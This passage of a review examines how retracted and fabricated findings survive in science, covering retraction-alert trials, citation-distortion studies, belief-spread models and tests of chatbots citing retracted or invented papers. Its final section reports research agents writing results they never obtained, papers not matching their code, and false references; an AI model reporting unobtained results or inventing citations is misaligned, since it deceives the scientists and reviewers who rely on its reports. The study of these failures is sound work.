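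Authors also gain little from correcting a review. It already counts as a publication, and a correction may embarrass them. Some will have retired or moved to other subjects and no longer have the data files. An author who ignores an email about an old review usually faces no consequences, because readers can't see that anyone sent it.

The RetractoBot trial counted new citations but not corrections, so RetractoBot could have reduced new citations without getting any earlier paper corrected. Avenell's trial did measure corrections, and its emails led to many more replies than corrections. Correcting old errors will probably need different methods from preventing new ones.

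### Checking references before publication

Journals can automatically compare a manuscript's reference list with the open retraction data. The publisher would run the check, an editor would ask about any matches, and the authors would have to remove the retracted study or justify keeping it. This would add little work unless the manuscript was a meta-analysis that needed recalculating.

VITALITY gives a rough limit on what this could achieve for reviews. A perfect check on the day of publication could have caught the 38% of its reviews that came out after a retraction, but not the other 62%, because no journal had yet retracted any of their trials.

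*Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* points out that a retraction may come while a review is in preparation or in press, so journals would need to check for retracted citations at submission and again just before publication. The checks would also need to cover supplementary files. Neither randomised trial tested such checks, so their effect is unknown. Unlike RetractoBot's emails, though, they reach the person who is about to cite the retracted paper, and the editor can refuse to publish until that person responds.

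### Marks on dependent papers

For reviews already in print, Avenell and colleagues propose that journals mark publications that cite retracted work until the citing authors resolve the concerns. Uncorrected reviews now look sound to readers, who would instead see a warning for as long as the authors did nothing.

A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *JAMA tells readers caution advised* (2017) suggested a simpler version, a note on the PubMed record saying that the paper cites a study that a journal later retracted. A database could add such notes automatically by combining its citation links with the open retraction data. But most of them would probably be false alarms, and readers would soon learn to ignore them. Xu and colleagues found only about one review that had pooled retracted trials for every hundred citations of those trials.

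A better plan would be to automatically mark only the reviews and guidelines that used a retracted study as evidence, and have a person decide whether their conclusions change. In Avenell's trial, the researchers expected a change in about half of such publications, so a warning would often be justified. It should say only that the publication includes a retracted study, because its authors did nothing wrong and their conclusions may still be correct.

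It is unclear who would be responsible for this work. The publisher that retracts a trial knows about the problem but often doesn't own the journals that published reviews relying on the trial. NISO's recommendations make publishers responsible for correcting associated articles and adding a note about the retraction, but they give no publisher authority over another's journals. COPE's 2025 guidance covers reviews that rely on retracted content, which gives the journal that published a review a reason to act once someone has told it about the retraction.

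### Regularly updated reviews

Some organisations, including Cochrane, publish new versions of their reviews. During an update, the authors can recheck every included study, remove any retracted ones and repeat the calculations. The new version replaces the old one, so readers don't have to find a separate correction notice.

Updating a review works only if its authors recheck the old studies as well as searching for new ones, and they have to keep doing so. Xu and colleagues found Cochrane reviews whose authors had removed retracted trials in an update, after which journals retracted more trials in the same reviews. About 17% of the affected meta-analyses in VITALITY came from Cochrane reviews, so reviews from an organisation that updates its work can still be affected.

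The review teams would have to do most of this work, and funders would have to pay them for years after the first publication. That may be worthwhile for a review that supports a treatment guideline, but no one will do it for every review. It would be cheaper to check all published reviews against the retraction data automatically and update only those that include a retracted paper. Guideline panels would need to be alerted too, because correcting a review doesn't change a recommendation based on its earlier version.

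## Models of how a false finding outlives its retraction

Several papers can rest on the same false data, so correcting one may leave the others looking like independent support. Simple models show how much false belief could then survive a retraction, and why news of the retraction may not reach everyone who needs it. Their results depend on assumptions about how scientists read and talk to each other, and researchers can check some of these assumptions against citation data.

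### One data set counted three times

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A study favours the claim by a factor of 4 if its result is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Bayes' rule tells a reader to multiply the odds by 4 for each independent study, so after k studies they are

odds = (1/9) × 4ᵏ

Now suppose three papers support the claim, but the second and third only reanalyse the data set in the first, which its author invented.

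| What the reader counts | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent studies | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| The two papers left after the original's retraction | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Nothing, after removing all three | 1 to 9 | 10% |

A reader who disregards the original paper because it was retracted still thinks the claim is probably true. Even genuine data should have counted only once, which would have given the claim odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance of being true.

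The result depends on the reader treating the three papers as independent. Fu and Schneider note that systematic reviewers group articles about the same study to avoid counting the same patients twice. But the articles may not reveal the overlap, and someone who reads a few papers for a general impression has no such procedure. Citation indexes can't show how often readers double-count, because they don't record which data a paper used.

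Real cases are rarely this simple. If the third paper also contained a genuine experiment, a reader would have to work out how much support that experiment gave on its own.

### How news of a retraction spreads

The example assumes that the reader hears about the retraction. LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2020), in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, modelled what happens when the news has to pass from person to person, much as a disease does. Each simulated person is neutral (has never heard of the false finding), believes it, or knows that it has been retracted. At the start, one person believes the finding. Another learns of the retraction, either immediately or after a delay. In each round, the program pairs two contacts at random:

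- If a believer meets a neutral person, the neutral person becomes a believer.
- If someone who knows about the retraction meets a believer, the believer accepts the correction.
- If someone who knows about the retraction meets a neutral person, nothing happens.

In the model, nobody is stubborn or biased. People share what is relevant, and a retraction is relevant only to those who believed the finding.

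If people never stop sharing what they know, and some chain of contacts connects everyone, the false belief always dies out, because every remaining believer eventually receives the correction. Before then, the belief can spread widely. Its peak averaged about 90% of people in groups of 1,000 and 40% in groups of 10.

If people instead share a piece of news for only a limited number of rounds after learning it, some believers never meet anyone who is still sharing the retraction, and they keep the false belief permanently. In a group of 100 where anyone can meet anyone, a person takes part in about one round in 50, so a limit of 200 rounds allows about four conversations. With a limit of 25 rounds, neither the false belief nor the retraction spread. With 75 or 100, only the false belief spread, and with 400, the retraction largely replaced it.

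#### Timing and source

Late retractions sometimes worked better than early ones. With a limit of 200 rounds, longer delays left fewer people with a false belief at the end. If the retraction appears when only one person in 100 believes the finding, the first person to learn of it will probably spend all four conversations with people who have no false belief to correct. If almost everyone believes the finding by then, that person will pass the correction on in nearly every conversation.

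This advantage is a poor reason for a journal to delay a retraction. In the model, delay also increased the number of people who ever held the false belief, and in real life those people might have treated patients or planned trials while they believed it. The advantage exists only because people stop talking about the retraction. LaCroix and colleagues suggest that journals and search engines could keep sharing the retraction indefinitely, which would restore the conditions in which the false belief dies out.

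Retractions also worked better when they came from the person who had introduced the finding, because the correction could spread through the same contacts. Fewer people were left believing a false finding when a well-connected founding member retracted it than when a newcomer refuted it. LaCroix and colleagues also divided 100 simulated people into two groups, with about 490 links inside each group and ten between them. A retraction was less successful when it started in the opposite group from the false finding, partly because people there often stopped sharing the retraction before the false finding reached them. Milder separation had little effect, and the team was not sure why.

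#### What citation data say about the model

In the model, delaying a retraction helps because it gives the finding time to become better known. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, which O'Connor co-wrote, therefore tested whether retraction reduces citations more for highly cited papers. It did in absolute numbers, but that is almost inevitable because highly cited papers have more citations to lose. Proportional losses, a harder test, gave weaker support. Papers with more than 30 citations before retraction lost proportionally more than those with 1 to 8 (p = 0.03), but neither group differed significantly from papers with 9 to 30. Papers with no earlier citations did not fit the pattern.

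Highly cited papers also attracted more online attention when journals retracted them, about one extra mention for every five earlier citations. This fits the model, but a simpler possible explanation is that journalists report on retractions of famous papers.

The data do not support delay itself as an explanation. In Kühberger's sample, papers retracted within two years of publication lost at least as large a share of their citations as those retracted later.

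The assumption that many people never hear about a retraction has better support, since four in five authors who answered RetractoBot's emails had not known about the retraction. Separation between groups seems to matter less. In Woo and Walsh's data, an extra standard deviation of distance between fields raised the probability that a citation came after the retraction by only about one percentage point, from an average of 38%.

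In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with controls from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls. The ratio was 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 a year later. The gradual fall is consistent with news passing from person to person, but manuscripts already in press at the time of the retraction would also produce it.

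The model treats every retracted finding as false, which is not always right. Van der Vet and Nijveen's *Propagation of errors in citation networks* examines a *Nature* paper that claimed blocking a certain protein prevents a form of cell death. The paper was retracted after other groups failed to reproduce the result, but two later papers by different researchers suggested that it might be correct. Some scientists who keep citing a retracted paper may have reasons to believe it.

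### How citations alone can build a fact

A false belief can also survive in papers that contain no evidence for it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped the literature on one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them about it. He read the text around each citation and recorded whether it supported the claim.

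He identified the ten most authoritative papers using a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. All ten favoured the claim, but only four contained data on whether the protein was present in patients' muscles. Those four came from a single laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other, so a reader could count the same evidence twice, as in the worked example.

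Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories had examined muscle samples from 35 patients. A typical sample contains thousands of fibres, but the laboratories found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven. Two more critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so hostility to a rival group does not fully explain why the critical data were neglected.

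Greenberg named several ways in which citation had strengthened the claim:

| Term | What authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | The six critical papers received 6% of the 214 citations to original data |
| Amplification | Support the claim by citing papers that have no data on it | 95% of all citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group |
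| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, though it found no amyloid in three of five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | A suggestion that amyloid "may represent early changes" became a statement that it comes first |
| Dead-end citation | Cite a paper that doesn't address the claim | 9 of 37 citations about whether amyloid comes first |
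| Back-door invention | Cite short abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations of 12 abstracts |

A further kind, title invention, is a title that announces an experimental result the paper doesn't contain.

A citation path is a chain of citations leading from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The growth in paths exaggerates the growth in support, because one new citation of a well-connected review can add thousands of paths, but it does show how much of the literature depended on a few reviews.

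Grant proposals also contained these distortions. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, all of which the agency had funded. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or some form of invention.

Greenberg did not allege fraud or test whether the claim was true. His conclusion that citation had created a shared belief assumes that authority in a citation network reflects what researchers think. That assumption is reasonable here, since at least 200 articles described the claim as likely or established. To test whether citation bias could explain the imbalance, he altered the network so that supportive statements also cited the critical data available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities.

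One citation map can't show how common these patterns are, but other fields show similar ones. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* mapped citations among 51 studies of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article questioning the operation's effectiveness received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced common figures on irrigation's share of food production and water use through thousands of documents, looking for citation chains that ended without support. The bias can be much milder. In research on the chemical bisphenol A, *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those reporting none.

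### When negative results stay unpublished

Even careful citation cannot help if most of the evidence against a claim is never published. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled a community that repeatedly tests one claim. Each test wrongly supports a false claim with probability α and wrongly fails to support a true one with probability β. Journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule until it is high enough to accept the claim as fact (above 99.9%, for example) or low enough to reject it (below 0.1%).

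A positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − β)/α, where α is the false-positive rate and β is the false-negative rate. A negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, a positive result multiplies the odds by 12 and a negative one divides them by about 2.4, so it takes almost three negative results to cancel one positive.

In 100 tests of a false claim, about 5 results will be positive and 95 negative. If journals publish all the positive results and one in five negative ones, readers see 5 positive results and 19 negative ones, which lower the odds that the claim is true by a factor of about 55. If journals publish only one negative result in ten, readers see 9 or 10 negative results alongside the same 5 positive ones, and the odds rise about 67-fold. Nissen and colleagues found in simulations that, with these error rates and strict thresholds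 for acceptance, a false claim would probably be accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

When too few negative results are published, demanding more evidence doesn't solve the problem, because each new publication tends to strengthen belief in the false claim. It helps much more if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, as may happen when editors find them surprising.

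#### Adding fabrication to the model

Nissen and colleagues also let the real rate of false positives exceed the rate readers assume, to represent practices like trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Fabrication is an extreme case because fabricators can report a positive result every time. With the same error rates as before, belief in a false claim rises on average once fabricated studies make up about 22% of all studies, even if journals publish every honest negative result. If journals publish only half of the honest negative results, the threshold falls to about 10%. Fujii and Sato supplied far larger shares of the trials on some questions.

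In the model, a retraction may also come too late to change minds. If belief starts at even odds, three positive papers and no negative ones raise it above 99.9%, and testing stops. Retracting one of the three lowers the odds from 1,728:1 to 144:1, but belief is still over 99%, and nobody is running the experiments that could lower it further. In reality, scientists can reopen a settled question, and Nissen and colleagues expect them to do so when an accepted fact conflicts with others.

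#### Do readers allow for the missing results?

The model's results depend on readers not correcting for missing negative studies. There is good evidence that such studies go missing. Among antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials, but they published only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative and another 5 as positive. This doesn't show that readers failed to allow for the gap, and some reviewers do search trial registers for unpublished results.

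Citation data suggest that readers can also miss negative results that are in print. In Greenberg's network, the supportive papers with original data averaged about 50 citations each and the critical ones about two. Someone who found studies by following references would have seen a literature nearly as one-sided as if the critical papers had never been published. Citation bias in the bisphenol A literature was much weaker. It would not be enough to establish a false claim under the error rates used here unless many negative results also went unpublished.

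A later model, in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, tested the remedy of publishing more negative results. Under two funding rules, this reduced false findings only when negative results earned laboratories nearly as much prestige as positive ones. Otherwise, laboratories with less rigorous methods kept their advantage.

Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to modest facts that a field settles after one or two dozen studies. They exclude claims with massive support, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

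### Correction has to follow dependence

In the worked example, the reader's belief returned to 10% only after they had removed every paper that relied on the invented data. Correcting a real literature likewise requires finding the papers whose conclusions depend on the false result, and a list of references doesn't identify them.

Fu and Schneider used a case of faulty software to show that a paper can cite flawed work without depending on the flaw. In 2019 chemists reported that a widely used program for working out the structure of molecules could give different answers on different operating systems. A news headline warned of errors in more than 100 published studies, and the chemists' report named ten articles as affected. Fu, who has a doctorate in chemistry, read all ten. Three cited the program's protocol only for a data-fitting method that the protocol had taken from an earlier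 paper. Two used a step that came before the faulty one, and one mentioned the protocol as an example of earlier success. The other four might have been wrong, but they gave too little detail to tell.

Fu and Schneider also distinguish between a statement supported by a single citation and one supported by several. Losing one of several sources usually does less damage, but only if the sources are independent. If they all used the same invented data, citing several gives no extra protection.

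Checking reference lists for retracted work is a poor way to screen for papers that will themselves be retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi recorded which of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited work that had been retracted by January 2024, then checked which of those papers were themselves retracted by October 2026. The rate was 0.27% among papers with one retracted reference and 0.035% among those with none. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had about three times the odds of retraction. But 84% of the papers later retracted cited no retracted work, and over 99% of the papers that did cite it were not retracted.

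A citing paper's later retraction is an imperfect sign that it depended on a fraudulent paper, because an honest paper that relied on a fraud may need only a correction. This matters especially for reviews, which made up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references, but only about 0.1% of those reviews were later retracted. Some had probably discussed the retracted papers without relying on them, and others may have needed corrections that the study didn't count.

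When publishers release a paper, they could record which earlier work it depends on. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* provides a machine-readable vocabulary for describing citations, and *Micropublications* proposes linking each claim to the data and methods that support it. According to Fu and Schneider, expert curators need 10 to 20 minutes per article to make those links, which would be a lot of work across a whole literature. As a first step, authors could do less work by naming each data set they used with a permanent identifier. A database search could then find all three papers in the worked example once the fabrication was exposed, even if the later two had never cited the original.

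## What language models do with retracted and invented papers

Many scientists now learn about a finding from a language model's summary, without opening the original paper or anything that cites it. Whether the summary includes a warning about a retraction depends on the text the model worked from. Researchers have tested this with well-known retracted papers and with an invented disease.

### Training and search

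Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across a huge collection of text. The model retains associations between words and ideas rather than the papers as files, so nobody can go back and label one of them. These associations tend to be stronger for statements that appeared often. This puts retractions at a disadvantage, because the notice is one short document while the finding may appear in news coverage and hundreds of later papers. In the post-retraction citations that Jodi Schneider's team read, for example, a model's training text would include about 21 mentions of the omega-3 trial without a warning for every one with a warning.

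Many chatbots also search when they receive a question. A program turns the question into a query, fetches matching pages or passages and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers from that text and its training. Search can supply a retraction notice published after training ended, but only if the notice is in the fetched text. It may be missing because the database record lacks a retraction label, as CINAHL's records did, or because the program fetched only the abstract or an old copy from another website.

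### Famous retractions without web access

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models could identify retracted articles from their training alone. He used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. He gave each model the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles, one at a time, and asked whether the article had been retracted. The models had a better chance with these articles than with ordinary retractions, because the articles had attracted unusual attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, and journals had retracted them all at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

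GPT OSS identified 29 of the 161 papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). Wrong answers often included the explanation that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models had used only the information in the prompt.

All three models correctly identified the same 14 articles. By chance, they would have agreed on fewer than one, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. But their explanations for the retractions were usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to concerns about fabricated data. The reason given in the journal's notice was that the paper did not accurately describe the materials, measurements and data processing.

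Thelwall also checked for false alarms with 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals. Given the full texts, the models wrongly called an article retracted 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers, though nearly half of all replies were unusable. Given only titles and abstracts, they did so 28 times. In one false alarm, a model invented a complete retraction notice, with the wrong journal name and an accusation that the researchers had copied text, equations and figures.

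Because retractions are rare, even an error rate of about 0.06% for titles and abstracts can produce more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 papers are retracted and the models identify 15% of them, their average in this test. They would correctly flag 30 papers, miss 170 and flag about 57 that had not been retracted. About two in three warnings would therefore be false, and the share would probably be higher in practice because most retracted papers are less famous than those in the test.

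The models were no better at spotting a bad paper by reading it. When Thelwall asked them to report only clear errors in the research methods, Gemma reported some in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. In a manual check of 30 articles, some of the supposed errors were not errors, and others were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Two articles had plausible problems that were too complex to confirm.

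### Grading papers and checking their claims

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini grade 217 well-known articles, a task in which a retraction ought to matter. Journals had retracted most of the articles, and the others had corrections, expressions of concern or published criticism. The model graded each article 30 times from its title and abstract, using the scale British universities use in the national research assessment, where 4 means world-leading and 3 internationally excellent.

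None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles received an average grade between 3 and 4. The lowest-scoring articles mostly drew general complaints, such as a small sample or a lack of novelty.

Because the prompt didn't mention retractions, the experiment can't show whether the model had never learned of them or had failed to use what it had learned. That was one reason for asking about them directly in the 2026 test. In the earlier experiment, two articles were accidentally entered with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and their average grades were 1.01 and 1.13. The model may have responded to the notice or to the lack of any research to grade, but either way, the text in the prompt made a large difference.

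In a second experiment, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the same model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were that the claim was true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1% were that it was false. For 12 claims, all ten answers were that the claim was true. The model endorsed at least one claim that is certainly wrong, from a paper retracted in 2012 that had used a forged fossil to name the earliest known species of cheetah.

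A retracted claim can still be true, so the two thirds is not an error rate. The experiment had no comparison group of similar claims from sound papers, so it can't show whether retraction made the model's answers any more sceptical. The answers were more cautious on some prominent health questions. They consistently cast doubt on five claims, three of them about Covid-19, including one about ivermectin. Those claims had attracted much public criticism, which would have been in the training text, whereas few people had written about the cheetah claim.

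### The 84 stem-cell articles

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on 93 retracted articles about stem cells. ChatGPT based its answer on a retracted article 74 times and Grok 69 times, with 59 articles in common, so at least one of them used 84 of the 93. (One passage in the paper gives Grok's total as 53, but the table and the rest of the text give 69.)

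The figure of 84 overstates the problem. The researchers gave the chatbots each article's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so the retracted article was the right answer, and the failure was naming it without a warning. ChatGPT mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of its answers (the paper gives both figures), and Grok in 32. That leaves roughly 27 answers from ChatGPT and 37 from Grok that presented a retracted study as sound.

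DeepSeek used only one of the retracted articles, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. Grok did so in 15 and ChatGPT in 5. When the researchers asked about 20 articles that had not been retracted, DeepSeek invented details for all 20. DeepSeek would have ranked best if the researchers had counted only the retracted papers each model used, but it was the least useful of the three to anyone looking for real evidence.

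### Tools that search

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, including general chatbots and three products designed for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus). The team used 15 retracted articles, made up of the ten most cited on Retraction Watch's list and five retracted shortly before the test. The 15 included Wakefield's vaccine paper and Lesné's Alzheimer's paper.

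For each retracted article, the team asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. A tool passed only if it got all five right. The table's third column gives the number of retracted articles that appeared without a warning in answers to the first two questions. The last column shows how often the rating changed when the team repeated a question.

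| Tool | All five answers right (of 15) | Appeared without a warning (of 15) | Changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

To pass, a tool had to give a long run of correct answers. A tool with an 88% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would pass for only 53% of articles, the same share as ChatGPT 5. The team also counted vague wording such as "heavily criticized" as wrong. The third column is easier to interpret, and it shows that even the best tools sometimes recommended a retracted paper without comment. A low number there can reflect caution, but it can also mean that the tool failed to find the retracted articles.

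Surprisingly, the research products did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on their own databases, which may not regularly take in retraction notices from PubMed or publishers. They could not confirm this, and the comparison is rough because it covered only three such products and 15 articles.

Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas and colleagues tested whether 21 chatbots could identify the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, along with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

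These false alarm rates are far above the 0.1% or less in Thelwall's test. Boldt's reputation probably explains much of the difference, since text about him often includes the word "retracted". The association may also have extended to people who share his name. The prompt also implied that some of the papers were retracted. An author who wants to know a paper's formal status needs a correct answer, even though there are good reasons to distrust Boldt's remaining papers. When the team repeated the exercise with seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to phrases like "worth double-checking".

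A program can look up whether a paper has been retracted, so AI tools shouldn't rely on a model's training for this. A tool could check every reference in its answer against the open Retraction Watch data before showing the answer to the user. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend a check of this kind, since developers can't realistically remove a retracted paper from a trained model. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes that developers include the handling of retracted papers when they evaluate AI systems for science, which would expose products that omit the check.

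All these tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better, especially if they search by default, but that also depends on the databases.

### Bixonimania

Checking whether a paper has been retracted doesn't help when the paper is false but nobody has retracted it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created two such papers to find out whether chatbots would repeat them. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and darkened eyelids. The name was a clue that the condition was fake, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

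The team published a blog post about the condition in March 2024 and put two papers on a preprint server in late April and early May. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the jokes in them. The lead author's name meant roughly "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up.

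In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that mentioned darkened eyelids but not bixonimania. Retraining a model usually takes months, so answers that appeared within weeks probably drew on web search. Some may have relied on the blog alone, since the first preprint didn't appear until 26 April.

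The invented name made repetition more likely because a search for "bixonimania" in spring 2024 could find only what the team had written. A search for a false claim about a well-studied disease would also find genuine research that could contradict it. The clinical style may have helped too. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts and found that the models' safeguards could not reliably separate true from invented claims written in familiar clinical language.

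People repeated the claim too. In November 2024, three dermatologists at a medical school in northern India published a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. Their paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. It cited one of the fake preprints, whose title in the reference list described its method as "an RCT with an r-BS design".

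*Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, by Tangermann, reports that the journal acted only after a reporter for *Nature* asked about the study. The journal retracted it on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editors had lost confidence in the work because three of its references were irrelevant, including one to a "fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the decision.

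By March 2026, ChatGPT's answers had become inconsistent. Tangermann reports that it called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" that month, but described the disease as real a few days later.

The *Cureus* authors examined their own patients and found worse dark circles in people who spent more time looking at screens. The fake preprint seemed to support that result, but removing it would not change any of their numbers, so the study was not a dependent paper in the sense used so far. It is unclear how the reference got into the article. A chatbot may have suggested it, or the authors may have found the preprint with an ordinary search and cited it without reading it, as people did long before chatbots existed.

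### Invented references in accepted papers

The bixonimania preprints existed, but language models also cite papers that nobody wrote, as DeepSeek did in the stem-cell test, and some of these references reach print. In January 2026 GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences. They appeared in about 50 of the more than 4,800 accepted papers it checked, or about 1%. Several experts had reviewed each paper. The conference organisers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

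Invented references also appear in medical journals. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of suspected inventions in open-access articles in PubMed Central, a large public archive. Typically, the title and authors looked plausible, but the identifier led to an unrelated paper. In one article on bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

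These cases show that reviewers and editors don't reliably check whether references exist, even though checking takes only about a minute each. They are therefore unlikely to notice when a real paper has been retracted. An invented reference makes a statement look as if someone had tested it, though it doesn't pass on anyone's false data. It is an extreme form of Greenberg's dead-end citation, because the cited paper doesn't exist.

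The audits don't measure how much harm the references did. An author might use a model to add references to an introduction after finishing sound experiments, or might rely on an invented study to choose a method. As with keystone citations, someone has to read the paper to find out which happened.

### From a chatbot's answer to a changed study

These tests give good evidence that models repeat retracted and invented work, often without a warning. For a repeated claim to change later research, a scientist has to ask a question that brings it up, believe the answer without checking it, and use the claim for something that matters, such as a drug dose or a sample size. None of the tests followed a scientist through these steps. Most also started from papers the researchers already knew were unreliable, so they don't show how often such papers turn up in answers to everyday questions.

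The tests also lack a comparison with what scientists would have done otherwise. Authors who cite a retracted biomedical paper mention the retraction only about 5% of the time, while ChatGPT did so in over 60% of the stem-cell answers that used a retracted article. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the chatbot had been asked about one particular study. A chatbot prevents an error when it warns an author who would otherwise have copied an old reference, but a summary without a warning makes things worse if the author would otherwise have looked up the paper on PubMed and seen the retraction banner.

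Citation records are unlikely to show which effect is larger. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing help from a language model. That leaves few recent papers without such signs for comparison, and the signs don't show whether the model also chose the references.

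An experiment could directly measure how chatbots affect scientists' reliance on retracted trials. Researchers could ask scientists to plan a study or write a short review on a subject that includes retracted trials, and randomly choose which of them may use a chatbot. They could then count how many in each group based a decision on a retracted trial, and how many noticed the retraction.

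## Fabricated results from research agents and their reuse by other agents

A chatbot can repeat a retracted finding, but a research agent can also add new false results. Research agents are AI systems that plan a study, run it with software tools and write up the results. Some begin by reading what other agents have written, so a false result could spread through many papers before any scientist looked at it. Four things would have to happen for it to spread this way, and the evidence is much better for the first than for the last.

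| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent reports a result it did not obtain | Observed repeatedly in tests |
| A faulty statement passes from one agent to another within a system | Observed, but a minority of the final faults in the system studied most closely |
| An agent builds on other agents' papers | Observed; building on a false paper is inferred |
| The wider literature becomes less reliable as a result | Inferred, mainly from models |

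### Results the agents did not obtain

The best-known early figure comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of AI agents on open-ended machine-learning research. Its developers found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases they inspected, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026). The figure doesn't separate invented results from real but invalid ones, and the agents tested are now out of date.

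For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, choosing the questions and running the experiments itself. Members of the team then compared every paper with the agent's code and result files.

| Agent | Papers that did not match the code or results | Papers with false references |
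|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% |

The middle column includes papers that described a setting or component the code did not contain, and the last column includes real references with wrong details, so these percentages are not rates of outright invention. But Kimi Code did invent some results and reported comparisons with methods it had never run. It planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and took about a third as long as Claude Code. Codex's papers mostly matched its files, but 41% of the papers relied on experiments too small to support much of a conclusion.

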